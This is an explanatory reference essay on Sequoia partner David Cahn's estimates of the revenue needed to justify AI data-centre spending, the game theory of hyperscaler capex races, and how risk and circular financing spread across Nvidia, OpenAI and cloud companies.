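# David Cahn's Game Theory of AI Capital Spending

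## How Cahn calculates the revenue that AI spending needs

David Cahn is a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm in Silicon Valley. Axios (2023) reported that he has degrees in finance and computer science. Before Sequoia he spent five years at the investment firm Coatue, where, according to Sequoia's profile, *David Cahn*, he led investments in AI companies including Runway and Hugging Face. In September 2023 he published an estimate of the revenue that the AI industry would need to earn to pay for its data centres, and he has updated it about once a year since.

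In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), posted on 30 November, Cahn called spending on data centres unsustainable but wrote that the fundamentals behind AI had never been stronger. He has a financial interest in the matter because his firm, Sequoia, backs AI startups, which spend much of their money on computing power. If the big companies build too much of it, the price falls and the startups gain, as Cahn has said openly since his first essay. In August 2026 Sequoia committed $10 billion, the biggest bet in its history, to AI and to reshoring manufacturing, defence and energy, as Dina reported in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’* (2026).

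The big builders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centre operations, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. For AI, they buy specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and the buildings, cooling, power equipment and backup generators that the chips need. Accountants class this as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on things that last for years. A company deducts the cost from its profit over the asset's useful life, and each year's deduction is called depreciation. In Dubach's example in *AI Capex Arms Race*, $175 billion of capex at Google's parent, Alphabet, spread evenly over five years, becomes $35 billion of depreciation a year.

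Cahn claims that AI spending runs far ahead of the revenue needed to repay it. In July 2024 he added a second claim, that rivalry between the big cloud companies helps to explain why the spending keeps rising. Either claim could be true without the other, since rivals might push each other into spending that pays off, and companies without rivals might overbuild out of optimism. The calculation below concerns only the first claim.

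### The formula

Cahn starts from Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia publishes them every quarter and most AI data centres run on its chips. In *AI's $200B Question* (2023), he used $50 billion for Nvidia's run-rate GPU revenue. Run-rate revenue is revenue from the latest month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so a company that sells $12.5 billion of chips in a quarter has a run rate of $50 billion.

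He then doubled the $50 billion to $100 billion, reasoning that each dollar of chips comes with about another dollar of other data-centre costs. Finally, he doubled it again because whoever uses the chips to sell a product has to make money too. He assumed that these sellers keep half their revenue after paying the direct cost of providing the product (a gross margin of 50%), so a cost of $100 billion requires $200 billion from customers.

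Every later version of the calculation follows the same steps. The second appeared in *AI’s $600B Question* (2024) and the third in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025), an essay mostly about researchers' pay. The fourth appeared in *AI’s $1.5T Question* (2026). In the table, the Nvidia figures for June 2024 and July 2026 were calculated backwards from Cahn's totals.

| Date | Nvidia run rate | With other data-centre costs (×2) | With 50% margin (×2) |
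|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50B | $100B | $200B |
| June 2024 | $150B | $300B | $600B |
| June 2025 | $210B | $420B | $840B |
| July 2026 | $375B | $750B | $1.5T |
| November 2026 (rerun) | $430B | $861B | $1.7T |

The last row is this reference's own calculation, not Cahn's. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, about 93%, came from data centres. Four such quarters make $430 billion, and doubling that twice gives roughly $1.7 trillion. Cahn prefers to use the projected fourth quarter, for which Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion. That quarter has an extra week, and the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. If the forecast is scaled to the usual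 thirteen weeks and data centres keep the same share of revenue, the result is about $1.8 trillion.

The required revenue is always four times Nvidia's data-centre run rate, so its rise from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion reflects only Nvidia's sales growth. If Nvidia charged more for the same chips, the requirement would rise even if no more computing power were built. Cahn's inputs have held up reasonably well. In June 2025 he assumed that Nvidia's run rate would reach about $210 billion by the end of that year. The growth rate in Nvidia's latest results implies data-centre sales of about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, or $205 billion a year.

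In the July 2026 post, Cahn also calculates the $1.5 trillion in a second way. He writes that most forecasts put the hyperscalers' data-centre capex for 2026 at around $750 billion. That sum already includes the buildings and the power equipment, so he only has to double it to account for margin.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the two calculations cover different buyers. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion. The other $47.5 billion, which doesn't belong in a total for hyperscalers, came from industrial firms, other businesses and AI clouds, including neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. On Cahn's rule of two dollars of capex per dollar of chips, Nvidia's hyperscale sales at the October rate would account for about $480 billion of the $750 billion a year. The rest must be chips from other makers, costs above Cahn's ratio, or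 capex that has little to do with AI. The two totals are close because, in 2026, the spending by other buyers that the capex-based figure omits happened to be about as large as the hyperscaler spending that the chip-based figure omits.

### Lifetime revenue, the $3 trillion and the "hole"

The $1.5 trillion is what customers would have to pay over the working life of one year's hardware. Cahn wrote of "lifetime revenue" in 2023 and used the word "lifetime" again in 2026. Much of the press has nevertheless treated the figure as annual. Tom's Hardware covered the 2024 edition under a headline about $600 billion per year, and TechSpot and Dubach also called the sum annual.

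If the hardware lasts five years, one year's purchases at the July 2026 level require about $300 billion in revenue a year for five years. If companies spent the same amount every year, five generations of hardware would be running side by side by the fifth year, each requiring $300 billion, for a total of $1.5 trillion a year. That annual figure therefore applies at the end of five years of level spending, but not to a build-out that is about three years old and has grown steeply throughout. Adding up the revenue requirements in Cahn's four editions and dividing by five gives a little under $630 billion a year for as long as all that hardware is in service.

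The figures in the four editions add up to $3.14 trillion, which is the source of the "$3 trillion" in the July 2026 post. This is Cahn's rough total of the lifetime revenue required by everything built since ChatGPT came out. He concedes in a footnote that an exact total would use the past twelve months' sales instead of run rates, which would lower it somewhat while sales are growing. In the post, spending for 2026 is about $750 billion and the revenue it requires is $1.5 trillion, while the $3 trillion covers the earlier years too. Fernholz, in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, mistook the $1.5 trillion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 and the $3 trillion for what the industry must earn to justify it.

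In the first two essays, Cahn then subtracted the revenue he thought AI might bring in and called the remainder a hole. For 2023 he allowed $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. OpenAI was making about $1 billion, which brought the total to $71 billion. Cahn seems to have rounded this up, since he put the hole at "$125B+". He described the inputs as dummy assumptions and meant them to be generous. In 2024 he kept them, added a few more companies, and put the hole at $500 billion. By June 2025 he thought he had probably overestimated the big companies' AI revenue, which would make both holes larger. The 2026 post doesn't include a hole.

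The subtraction is inconsistent because the $10 billion allowances are annual revenue, as the 2024 essay makes explicit, while the $200 billion is a lifetime sum. Revenue of $71 billion a year for five years would total $355 billion, more than enough to cover one year of capex at the 2023 level. The hole makes sense only if the same capex recurs every year, so that revenue has to pay for new chips as well as old ones. Cahn's wording, a hole to fill "for each year of CapEx at today's levels", fits that reading and is probably also where the press got the word "annual".

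### How well the multipliers hold up

Cahn still doubles chip spending to account for data-centre costs, but he has changed which costs the doubling covers. In 2023, he added a dollar of energy costs for each dollar spent on chips. In 2024, he treated chips as half of the "total cost of ownership" (the purchase price plus running costs), and the other half included energy, buildings and backup generators. By 2026, he was using the doubled figure for total data-centre capex, which excludes electricity bills.

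The 2023 version was wrong about energy. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put the electricity for each dollar of hardware at about $0.15 over five years, according to a summary of his objections in Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a similarly small figure for a different item, putting power generation at only about 7% of the cost of a data centre. If electricity had been the only other expense, $50 billion of chips would have required $115 billion of revenue, not $200 billion. Cahn replied in a footnote to the 2024 essay that he had used "energy" as shorthand for all the costs other than GPUs, and that Nvidia had arrived at the same half-and-half split in a presentation to analysts in October 2023, a few days after his first essay. That is a fair defence of the number, but not of the original explanation.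 The 2026 version counts only capex, so it omits electricity and comes out slightly low.

Cahn also changed how he applies the 50% margin. In 2023 it belonged entirely to the end user of the chips, such as a startup or a company like Starbucks, and Cahn noted that the cloud company's own profit would raise the required revenue further. In the 2026 version, the hyperscaler and the AI product company share a single 50% margin. If each earned 50%, the $750 billion of capex would require $1.5 trillion in cloud bills and $3 trillion in sales to customers. A shared margin of 30% instead of 50% would lower the required revenue to about $1.1 trillion, and 60% would raise it to about $1.9 trillion. All of these totals include a profit. Recovering the capex alone would take $750 billion plus running costs.

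Real margins do not settle which percentage is right. According to Bao Yilong's *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), investors on a podcast in October 2026 discussed leaked accounts showing that the AI developer Anthropic had an adjusted gross margin of 85% but an adjusted operating margin of 11% after its other costs. At a gross margin of 85%, each dollar of direct cost brings in nearly seven dollars of revenue, far more than the two that Cahn asks for. But developers usually book the cost of training new models as research, outside gross margin, even though training runs on the same kind of chips. The gap between the two margins shows how large the costs outside gross margin can be.

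The formula also has no term for time. A dollar that arrives in the fifth year is worth less than a dollar today, and by then the chips have newer competitors. At a 10% cost of capital, the rate Dubach uses, $300 billion a year for five years is worth about $1.14 trillion at the start. Yearly revenue would have to be nearly $400 billion to be worth $1.5 trillion. For the same reason, it helps to earn revenue early. One of the podcast's guests pointed out that the neocloud CoreWeave says it recovers its outlay in two and a half years on contracts that typically run for five. But CoreWeave's customers include other technology companies, and Cahn has asked from the beginning about "the customer's customer".

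Appenzeller's objection about existing businesses is harder to answer, at least as it applies to the hole. He observed that companies spend more than $200 billion a year on networking equipment, yet nobody expects $800 billion of "networking software" revenue to follow. Google, for example, uses its networks to sell advertisements and earns its return as advertising revenue. AI that improves the targeting of advertisements would pay for itself in the same way, but the revenue wouldn't be counted as sales of AI products. The investment would still need to bring in as much revenue, but comparing that requirement with AI product sales alone makes the hole look larger than it is. Appenzeller also thought that worldwide spending on information technology, about $5 trillion a year, could easily absorb $50 billion of GPUs, which was 1% of the total. The capex forecast for 2026 is 15% of that total,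 so this argument is now weaker.

The capex-based calculation also has a weakness. A Substack commenter writing as kjlabuz pointed out that hyperscalers' capex totals include Amazon's warehouses and delivery trucks, as well as routine replacement of servers that do ordinary cloud work. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. Cahn labels his $750 billion as data-centre capex, yet it exceeds Dubach's $690 billion total for all hyperscaler capex in 2026, which suggests that Cahn's figure does not exclude much. A calculation that starts from Nvidia's sales does not count spending on warehouses and trucks.

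Cahn concedes that the calculation misses every chip Nvidia does not make, including Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and other custom designs. He expects the figure to fall increasingly short as a result. Memory prices have also soared, so a dollar of GPUs now comes with more than a dollar of other costs, and doubling GPU spending underestimates the total. He calls the exercise napkin math. By his account, the $1.7 trillion estimate from Nvidia's latest quarter is more likely to be too low than too high on capex, but the assumed margin and timing could move it by hundreds of billions of dollars either way.

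## Why each company keeps raising its spending

The big cloud companies have sped up their AI spending, even though a company that believed Cahn's arithmetic would slow down. Cahn gave an explanation in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay Sequoia published in July 2024, a month after the $600 billion estimate.

Cahn begins by imagining that AI is certain to matter as much as the internet and that one company controls all of it. He thinks that company would take its time. It would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs, build power plants in the right places and then put data centres near fibre-optic cables. It would not commit to several years of capital spending at once, because models and chips keep changing and data centres have to change with them.

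So a person can believe in AI and still think that companies are building too fast. Cahn calls this a dispute about speed, not magnitude. Faith in AI is even a reason to go slower, since rapid progress makes today's facilities obsolete sooner. Once everyone has clusters of 100,000 chips, he points out, the big companies will have to find a use for their clusters of 50,000 and 25,000. (They could still run finished models for customers, so the older clusters would not be worthless.)

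Cahn argues that competition rushes the big cloud companies into spending more. He put the cloud market at $250 billion in 2024, about the size of the entire subscription software market, and he saw AI as both a threat to that business and a chance to enlarge it. When Microsoft or Amazon escalates, the other has a reason to keep up, and Google is competing with both. Each round of spending is easy to justify because the three companies, then worth more than $7 trillion together, can afford it.

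Scarcity adds to the pressure, because land, power and labour that one company passes up will go to another. The pressure is greatest on smaller firms, which may never get another chance to buy diesel generators and cooling systems if Microsoft and Amazon buy them up. Cahn concludes that if only companies that can survive big write-offs (losses booked when an asset turns out to be worth less than it cost) can keep competing, then "overbuilding may be perfectly rational" as a defence.

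Cahn's thought experiment makes it plausible that competition speeds up building, but it doesn't show that the competitive pace is too fast. A company without rivals would build slowly partly because scarcity lets it charge more, so its pace may be too slow for its customers.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by escalating, no matter what the other does, though both would gain if both held back. Cahn's essay doesn't use the term and has no table of payoffs. He probably used it a few weeks later on the venture capital podcast 20VC. Recall's automatic summary of the interview, *YouTube video summary* (2024), puts the phrase in quotation marks and applies it to companies that feel compelled to keep building. Another summary, *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024), also uses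 it, but 20VC's own episode notes do not. Neither summary is a transcript, and the term is familiar enough that a summariser could have added it.

The table below gives made-up payoffs for two cloud companies, A and B, after each has paid for its data centres. A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **A escalates** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

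If B holds, A gets 50 by holding and 70 by escalating. If B escalates, A gets 10 by holding and 30 by escalating. A gets 20 more by escalating in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both escalate and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding.

A's accounts would show heavy spending and a fall from 50 to 30, but its chief executive would say the alternative was 10. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes hyperscaler capex as partly defensive in this sense and warns that such spending can still destroy value. Its payback test requires yearly AI revenue to cover depreciation, running costs and a return on the capital invested. Ordinary cloud revenue that a company kept by spending would not count as AI revenue, so a defensive data centre could fail the test and still be worth building for its owner.

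Small changes to the numbers produce a different game. Suppose a company that holds out alone gets 35 instead of 10, perhaps because its customers are slow to leave. If B escalates, A now does better by holding (35 against 30), but if B holds, A still prefers to escalate (70 against 50). This game is called chicken, and in its stable outcomes one company escalates while the other holds. Each company would rather be the one that escalates, so both have a reason to announce enormous plans early in the hope that the other gives way. If they choose at the same moment, there is also an equilibrium in which each escalates with 80% probability. Both would then escalate 64% of the time, and an outsider could easily mistake the result for a prisoner's dilemma.

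If a company escalates alone, its extra capacity might stand idle or age before the customers arrive. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff for escalating alone from 70 in the original table to 45. A then does better by holding if B holds (50 against 45) and by escalating if B escalates (30 against 10). In this game, known as a stag hunt, mutual restraint is stable as long as each company trusts the other. With these numbers, A should hold only if it is more than 80% sure that B will.

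Cahn's wording arguably fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. He writes that Microsoft's escalation motivates Amazon to escalate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma Amazon would escalate whatever Microsoft did.

Which game the companies are in depends on how many customers leave a company that falls behind, whether it can win them back, and whether it can rent or build capacity later at a tolerable price. It also depends on whether a company that builds alone can fill its new data centres. If AI enlarges the market so much that both companies get more than 50 when both escalate, there is no dilemma, because both gain from the spending.

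No company publishes these payoffs, but the companies' behaviour gives some clues. About a year after the $600 billion essay, Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that Microsoft and Amazon were turning towards getting customers to use AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave had committed fully to AI spending. That split looks more like a game of chicken than a prisoner's dilemma, although the payoffs surely differ between companies.

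### Commodity or oligopoly

How badly a company fares if it holds back on spending depends on what kind of market AI computing is, and Cahn has described that market in ways that are in tension. In Sequoia Capital's $600 billion essay, he called GPU computing a commodity, metered by the hour, and argued that a steady flow of new entrants would push its price down towards the cost of running the machines. He contrasted it with the older cloud business built on ordinary processors, which had become an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. A month later, he attributed AI spending to the cloud companies' need to defend their oligopoly.

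The descriptions are consistent if they concern different products. The prize would be the older business of storage, databases and ordinary computing, which customers rarely move once they have set it up. Cloud companies would have to offer AI computing to keep those customers, much as a supermarket sells cheap milk to shoppers who will also buy their other groceries there.

But if AI computing is a commodity, a cloud company that is short of it can rent some from a neocloud and resell it. That lifts the holdout's payoff from 10 towards 35 and removes much of the urgency. Falling behind is dangerous mainly while capacity is scarce, which is also when sellers can charge well above cost. Cahn's claims about urgency and commodity prices therefore can't both hold at the same time. His argument works only if the shortage comes first and prices collapse later, which is a coherent account of a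 boom and a bust. His essays also differ on what is scarce. In June 2024 he wrote that the GPU shortage had almost ended, and in July he stressed land, power and labour.

Overbuilding as a defence has a similar weakness. It works best if rivals stay out and the survivors can later raise prices, but Cahn expects competition between the cloud companies to keep prices low for startups. Rivals have not stayed out so far. A large part of Nvidia's data-centre sales still goes to buyers other than hyperscalers, including neoclouds. According to Recall, Cahn acknowledged in the interview that heavy spending could also shut out newcomers and concentrate power in the largest companies.

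### What waiting is worth, and how a rival destroys it

Cahn's lone company waits because waiting has what economists call option value. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and has even odds of being worth 180, if demand is high, or 40, if demand is low. Its average worth is 110, so building today brings an expected gain of 10. If the company waits a year and learns the level of demand, it builds only if demand is high. It then gains 80 half the time, or 40 on average. At a 10% discount rate, that is about 36 in today's money, more than three times the expected gain from building today.

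The example leaves out the profit the company would lose by waiting a year and the better chips it could buy by waiting. Cahn gives the better chips a lot of weight. In an outlook for 2026 on Sequoia's site, he called outdated hyperscaler capex the most notable risk if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, arrives later than Silicon Valley had expected.

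If a rival might take the site, the power connection and the customers during that year, leaving the company with nothing, waiting is the better choice only while the chance of this is below about 72%. Above that, the company builds at once, accepting an expected gain of 10 and a 50% chance of losing 60. The rival can make the same calculation, so when one company hurries, the other has a reason to hurry too, even if neither is unusually optimistic about demand.

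In models of property development, this reasoning explains why developers sometimes build in a burst while demand and property values are already falling. A developer may prefer building in a weak market to letting a competitor build first. In some models of patent races, though, rivals facing very uncertain rewards all hold back, because each knows that moving first would set off an expensive race. That restraint is hard to recover once one rival has moved, and the cloud companies had all moved by 2024.

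Shortages strengthen the motive to move early. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, warned in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment may amplify over-investment, as firms try to lock in future capacity through long contracts.

### A model of the race

In *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul tries to measure how much this kind of race wastes. In his model, companies compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the revenue. They can gain a head start by committing capital early, and can finance this with debt or with circular deals, in which suppliers and customers fund one another.

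A textbook contest, much simpler than his model, shows why this leads to excess. Suppose two companies split a prize of 100 in proportion to what each spends. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and receives 50, for a profit of 25. If both spent only 10, each would still receive 50, and its profit would be 40. But either could then raise its spending to about 22, receive 68 and make a profit of nearly 47, so the restraint wouldn't last.

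When more companies compete, they spend a larger share of the prize and keep less. In this contest, *n* companies together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which is half for two companies, two thirds for three and four fifths for five. With five companies and a prize of 100, each spends 16, receives 20 and keeps 4. Cahn's game theory essay had three main players. In another essay for Sequoia, he listed five: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta, and Elon Musk's company xAI.

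The waste arises because the extra revenue a company wins by spending more comes from its rivals, so society gains nothing from it. In the real market, total revenue isn't fixed, since more computing power can make new products possible. Rungcharoenkitkul therefore compares companies' spending with the level that would be best for society, which is a better benchmark than the pace at which Cahn's unhurried monopolist would spend.

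He calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which *The AI investment race* describes as conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in few additional customers. Forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend $750 billion in 2026. Applied roughly to that figure, these ratios would put the efficient amount at $500 billion or $250 billion, either of which would still be a very large build-out.

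The BIS annual report uses the same kind of model to show that the sector's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) shrinks as companies commit more to capex between 2025 and 2030. The surplus can turn negative in a scenario where AI's productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing is withdrawn.

These estimates show how costly a race would be if companies are in one. A model that assumes firms are fighting over a few dominant positions is almost certain to produce over-investment, so its results can't be evidence that Microsoft or Google spends for that reason. The BIS writes only that the perception of a market with few winners may partly drive the investment. Cahn gave a reason to doubt that perception in 2024, when, according to Recall's summary, he said that the major AI companies had similar data and that the differences between their models mattered less than before. If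 customers can easily swap one model for another, several developers could share the market.

### Rivalry or optimism

Executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. In July 2024 Alphabet reported quarterly capex of $13 billion, almost double the figure of a year earlier. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that underinvesting was a dramatically greater risk for the company than overinvesting (Axios, 2024). He continued, "Not investing to be in the front here has a much more significant downside" (NZ Herald).

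Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Bloomberg the same month that there was a meaningful chance companies were overbuilding. He still thought the spending was rational, because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. On the Access podcast in September 2025, he said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in spending too little.

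A company could have reason to overbuild even without rivals. A baker who loses $4 of profit on every loaf she is short and $1 on every loaf left over should bake enough to meet demand on 80% of days, which means she will have bread to spare on most days. A monopolist with high hopes for AI could plan for spare data centres in the same way. Rivalry matters if running short is so expensive because customers switch to a competitor and stay there. Pichai's remark about being in front and Zuckerberg's about being out of position both offer some support for this. But chief executives also say such things to reassure shareholders, and Alphabet's shares fell 5% the day after Pichai's comments.

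Events that hit only one company would better show whether its competitors build to meet expected demand or for fear of being pre-empted. If a power shortage delays one company's data centres, a competitor that builds purely to meet demand has, if anything, a reason to build more, since it can pick up the customers the delayed company can't serve, while a competitor that fears pre-emption feels a little less pressure to build. If the first company instead announces a huge expansion, the demand-driven competitor should build less, because the new capacity will push prices down, while the fearful one should build more. Real cases are messier, since competitors may also take an expansion as a sign that demand is higher than they thought. When all the companies raise capex in the same week, that is weak evidence of either motive, because they report their results at about the same time and respond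 to the same advances in AI.

The use of existing capacity is another clue. A company that keeps ordering chips while its data centres stand half empty is probably responding to competitors, while one that is turning customers away has unmet demand to serve. The signs of demand are strong in 2026. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year and credited demand for AI infrastructure and services. Cahn also attributed the faster spending of 2026 to AI agents that can work on long tasks, and granted that AI coding had opened a clearer path to revenue. Rivalry probably explains less of the spending now than it did in 2024, when there was much less revenue.

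Meta doesn't fit the original argument well, because it had no cloud business to defend. According to Recall, Cahn said in the 20VC interview that this left Meta free to play offence while the cloud companies played defence. He later described the whole field as playing offence. *The Greatest Strategy Game in the History of the World* compares the competition to the video game StarCraft, with companies fighting over a finite supply of researchers, GPUs, power and capital. In the *Deus ex machina* essay, Cahn concluded that nothing short of AGI could justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade.

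Of these motives, defending a cloud business and grabbing scarce resources both require rivals, but a company could bet on AGI without any. An explanation that covers all of these motives is hard to prove wrong. But in 2024 Cahn accepted that optimism drives AI capex and argued only that it isn't the sole driver. The executives' own statements support that claim.

The BIS expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capex across 2025 and 2026, and finds that these commitments are outpacing their earnings and free cash flow. Some of them now borrow to keep up. Cahn's 2024 account no longer fits well on this point, because he thought each round of escalation was easy to justify when the companies had plenty of money.

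## Who bears the risk, and whether the spending is a bubble

If customers pay too little for AI, the loss on the data centres could fall on the chipmaker, the owner of the building, the cloud company that rents it or their lenders. Cahn calls this demand risk. His 2024 essay *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* describes how each company tries to keep the profit and pass the risk to someone else.

### How the cloud companies ended up with the risk

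TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, loses money on a new factory if orders stop coming. It therefore prefers to build just enough capacity, while Nvidia wants as much as it can get. TSMC dominates contract chipmaking and also serves Nvidia's competitors, so Cahn expected it to get its way and build less than peak demand would require.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that TSMC earns $1 on each unit of capacity it uses and loses $1 on each unit that stands idle. It should build enough to meet demand half the time. If Nvidia earns another $4 on each unit used, a single company that owned both businesses would earn $5 on each used unit and lose $1 on each idle one, so it would build enough to meet demand five times out of six. TSMC would build less because most of the extra profit would go to Nvidia, while TSMC would bear the whole loss. Nvidia could persuade it to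 build more by promising to pay for idle capacity, but then Nvidia would bear the risk.

The cloud companies took on risk by making long-term commitments to suppliers and data-centre developers. Makers of diesel generators and cooling systems doubted that the surge in orders would last, so the cloud companies committed to buying many years of supply in advance. Developers such as CyrusOne, QTS and Vantage start construction only after a tenant has signed a 15- or 20-year lease, on terms that repay the developer from that lease alone. For a $1 billion building financed at 7%, this requires rent of about $110 million a year for 15 years. The tenant owes that rent even if the building is empty, and if chips last five years, the lease covers three generations of them.

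The hyperscalers took a further risk on the chips. Cahn wrote that they competed for scarce supply and stockpiled GPUs that were already losing value, whereas a cautious company would put up an empty building and install GPUs as customers arrived. They also funded the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, and backed much of the debt that other companies took on to buy GPUs. End customers could switch suppliers or stop paying at any time.

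Cahn called this equilibrium fragile because it depended on a few companies. If they cut back, orders would fall all along the chain. Long contracts may slow the fall. According to Long Yue's *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌* (2026) ("Well-known tech investor Gavin Baker on the AI plunge"), Baker argued in August that no cloud company would dare to break a contract for memory chips during a glut, because the supplier would give that company's share to a competitor in the next shortage. Honoring the contracts would keep orders up for longer but leave the cloud companies with more surplus memory.

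### How Nvidia came to finance its customers

By October 2025, risk was moving to smaller cloud companies and to chip companies. In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, Cahn wrote that Oracle and CoreWeave had taken on demand that more cautious hyperscalers left behind. But these companies were much smaller than the hyperscalers, and lenders would not rely on data-centre demand 15 years ahead unless a stronger company backed the loan. The chip companies had money and wanted the sales. AMD offered OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for up to 10% of AMD as part of a deal for 6 gigawatts of capacity. Nvidia agreed to support CoreWeave if CoreWeave's future revenue fell short.

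The best-known of these circular deals began in September 2025, when Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The plan was to invest $10 billion for each gigawatt of data centres, up to ten gigawatts. Before the AI boom, one gigawatt of power could run about 20 very large data centres.

Cahn saw Nvidia's deal with OpenAI as vendor financing, in which a seller helps its customer pay. He put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity at $40 billion, including chips. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would pay OpenAI $10 billion in return for shares, and OpenAI and its partners would find the other $30 billion and build the data centre. Cahn usually assumes that chips make up half the cost, so Nvidia would receive about $20 billion for them. If the OpenAI shares kept their value, Nvidia would have sold its chips at full price,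 but if the shares became worthless, it would in effect have sold them at half price.

All 10 gigawatts would cost $400 billion and, at Cahn's 50% margin, would require $800 billion in lifetime revenue. Nvidia's $100 billion would cover a quarter of the cost. Nvidia expected its next generation of systems to cost up to $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which would raise the total cost to as much as $600 billion and the required revenue to $1.2 trillion. Cahn complained that companies obscured these sums by announcing deals in gigawatts.

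The chips and the data centre in such a deal are real, but the seller's revenue comes to depend on companies it has invested in. If those companies have too few paying customers, the seller's sales and the value of its investments both fall.

Nvidia and OpenAI never completed the $100 billion deal. In December they still had not signed it, and Fortune (2025) quoted an Nvidia filing that gave no assurance they would. The following February, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that "It was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). Later that month the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion share purchase (eWeek, 2026). Cahn was right about this deal when he judged in October that the circular deals looked more like statements of intent than firm commitments.

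In August 2026, Nvidia took on a different kind of risk by guaranteeing part of an arrangement for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the campus, which SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company, will build and own. Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion, but its shares fell when the news came out, and it capped the guarantee at $105 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026).

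Nvidia's guarantee applies only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to lease the site to another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to pay Nvidia back (Dina 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Dina describes the guarantee as covering the value of the buildings, not the rent, but Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* also lists portions of the lease and power payments.

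Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI can pay. If OpenAI failed while demand for AI was strong, another tenant would probably take the site and Nvidia would owe little. The guarantee becomes expensive if OpenAI fails when nobody else wants the capacity. Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling then too, and OpenAI's promise to repay would be worth little.

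Nvidia expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of systems in the first 4.25 gigawatts at the Ohio site, or about $35–47 billion per gigawatt. That is 70–80% of the total cost of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, whereas Cahn's formula assumes that chips make up half. If other sites have similar costs, doubling Nvidia's sales, as Cahn does, overstates the associated capex.

### The case for a bubble

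Asking whether AI is a bubble can mean asking whether AI is useful, whether investors have overpaid, or whether data centres will stand idle, and the answers can differ. The fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s were useful, yet much of their capacity stood idle for years and investors lost heavily. A neocloud can rent out every chip it owns and still be a terrible investment for someone who bought its shares at their peak price. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* finds that the danger varies by type of company. In its assessment, actual revenue substantially supports the valuations of the largest public infrastructure firms, while there is more speculation in privately held model developers and application companies with thin profits.

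Defenders of the spending often compare it to the railways, which ruined many investors but served the public for generations. In his $600 billion essay, which Sequoia Capital published in June 2024, Cahn gave several reasons why investors shouldn't take comfort from the comparison. Sellers of GPU time face many competitors, so they lack the pricing power of a railway that owns the only track between two cities. Railway investors lost a great deal of capital even with that power. Chips also lose value faster than track, because each new generation makes the previous one less attractive.

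Recent prices for AI models fit the point about competition. From October to November 2026, paid use grew by 79%, but the average price fell by 39% and spending rose by only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending had grown by 40% the month before. These figures cover only one month, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. If prices keep falling, though, even a data centre running at full capacity may not earn back what it cost to build.

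Cahn worried more about the size of the plans in 2025. AI leaders were talking about building 100 or even 250 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $4–10 trillion and require $8–20 trillion in lifetime revenue. He used these figures to argue that only AGI could justify the proposals. He also thought the chance of AGI implied by data-centre spending was rising, while the chance implied by what scientists were saying was falling.

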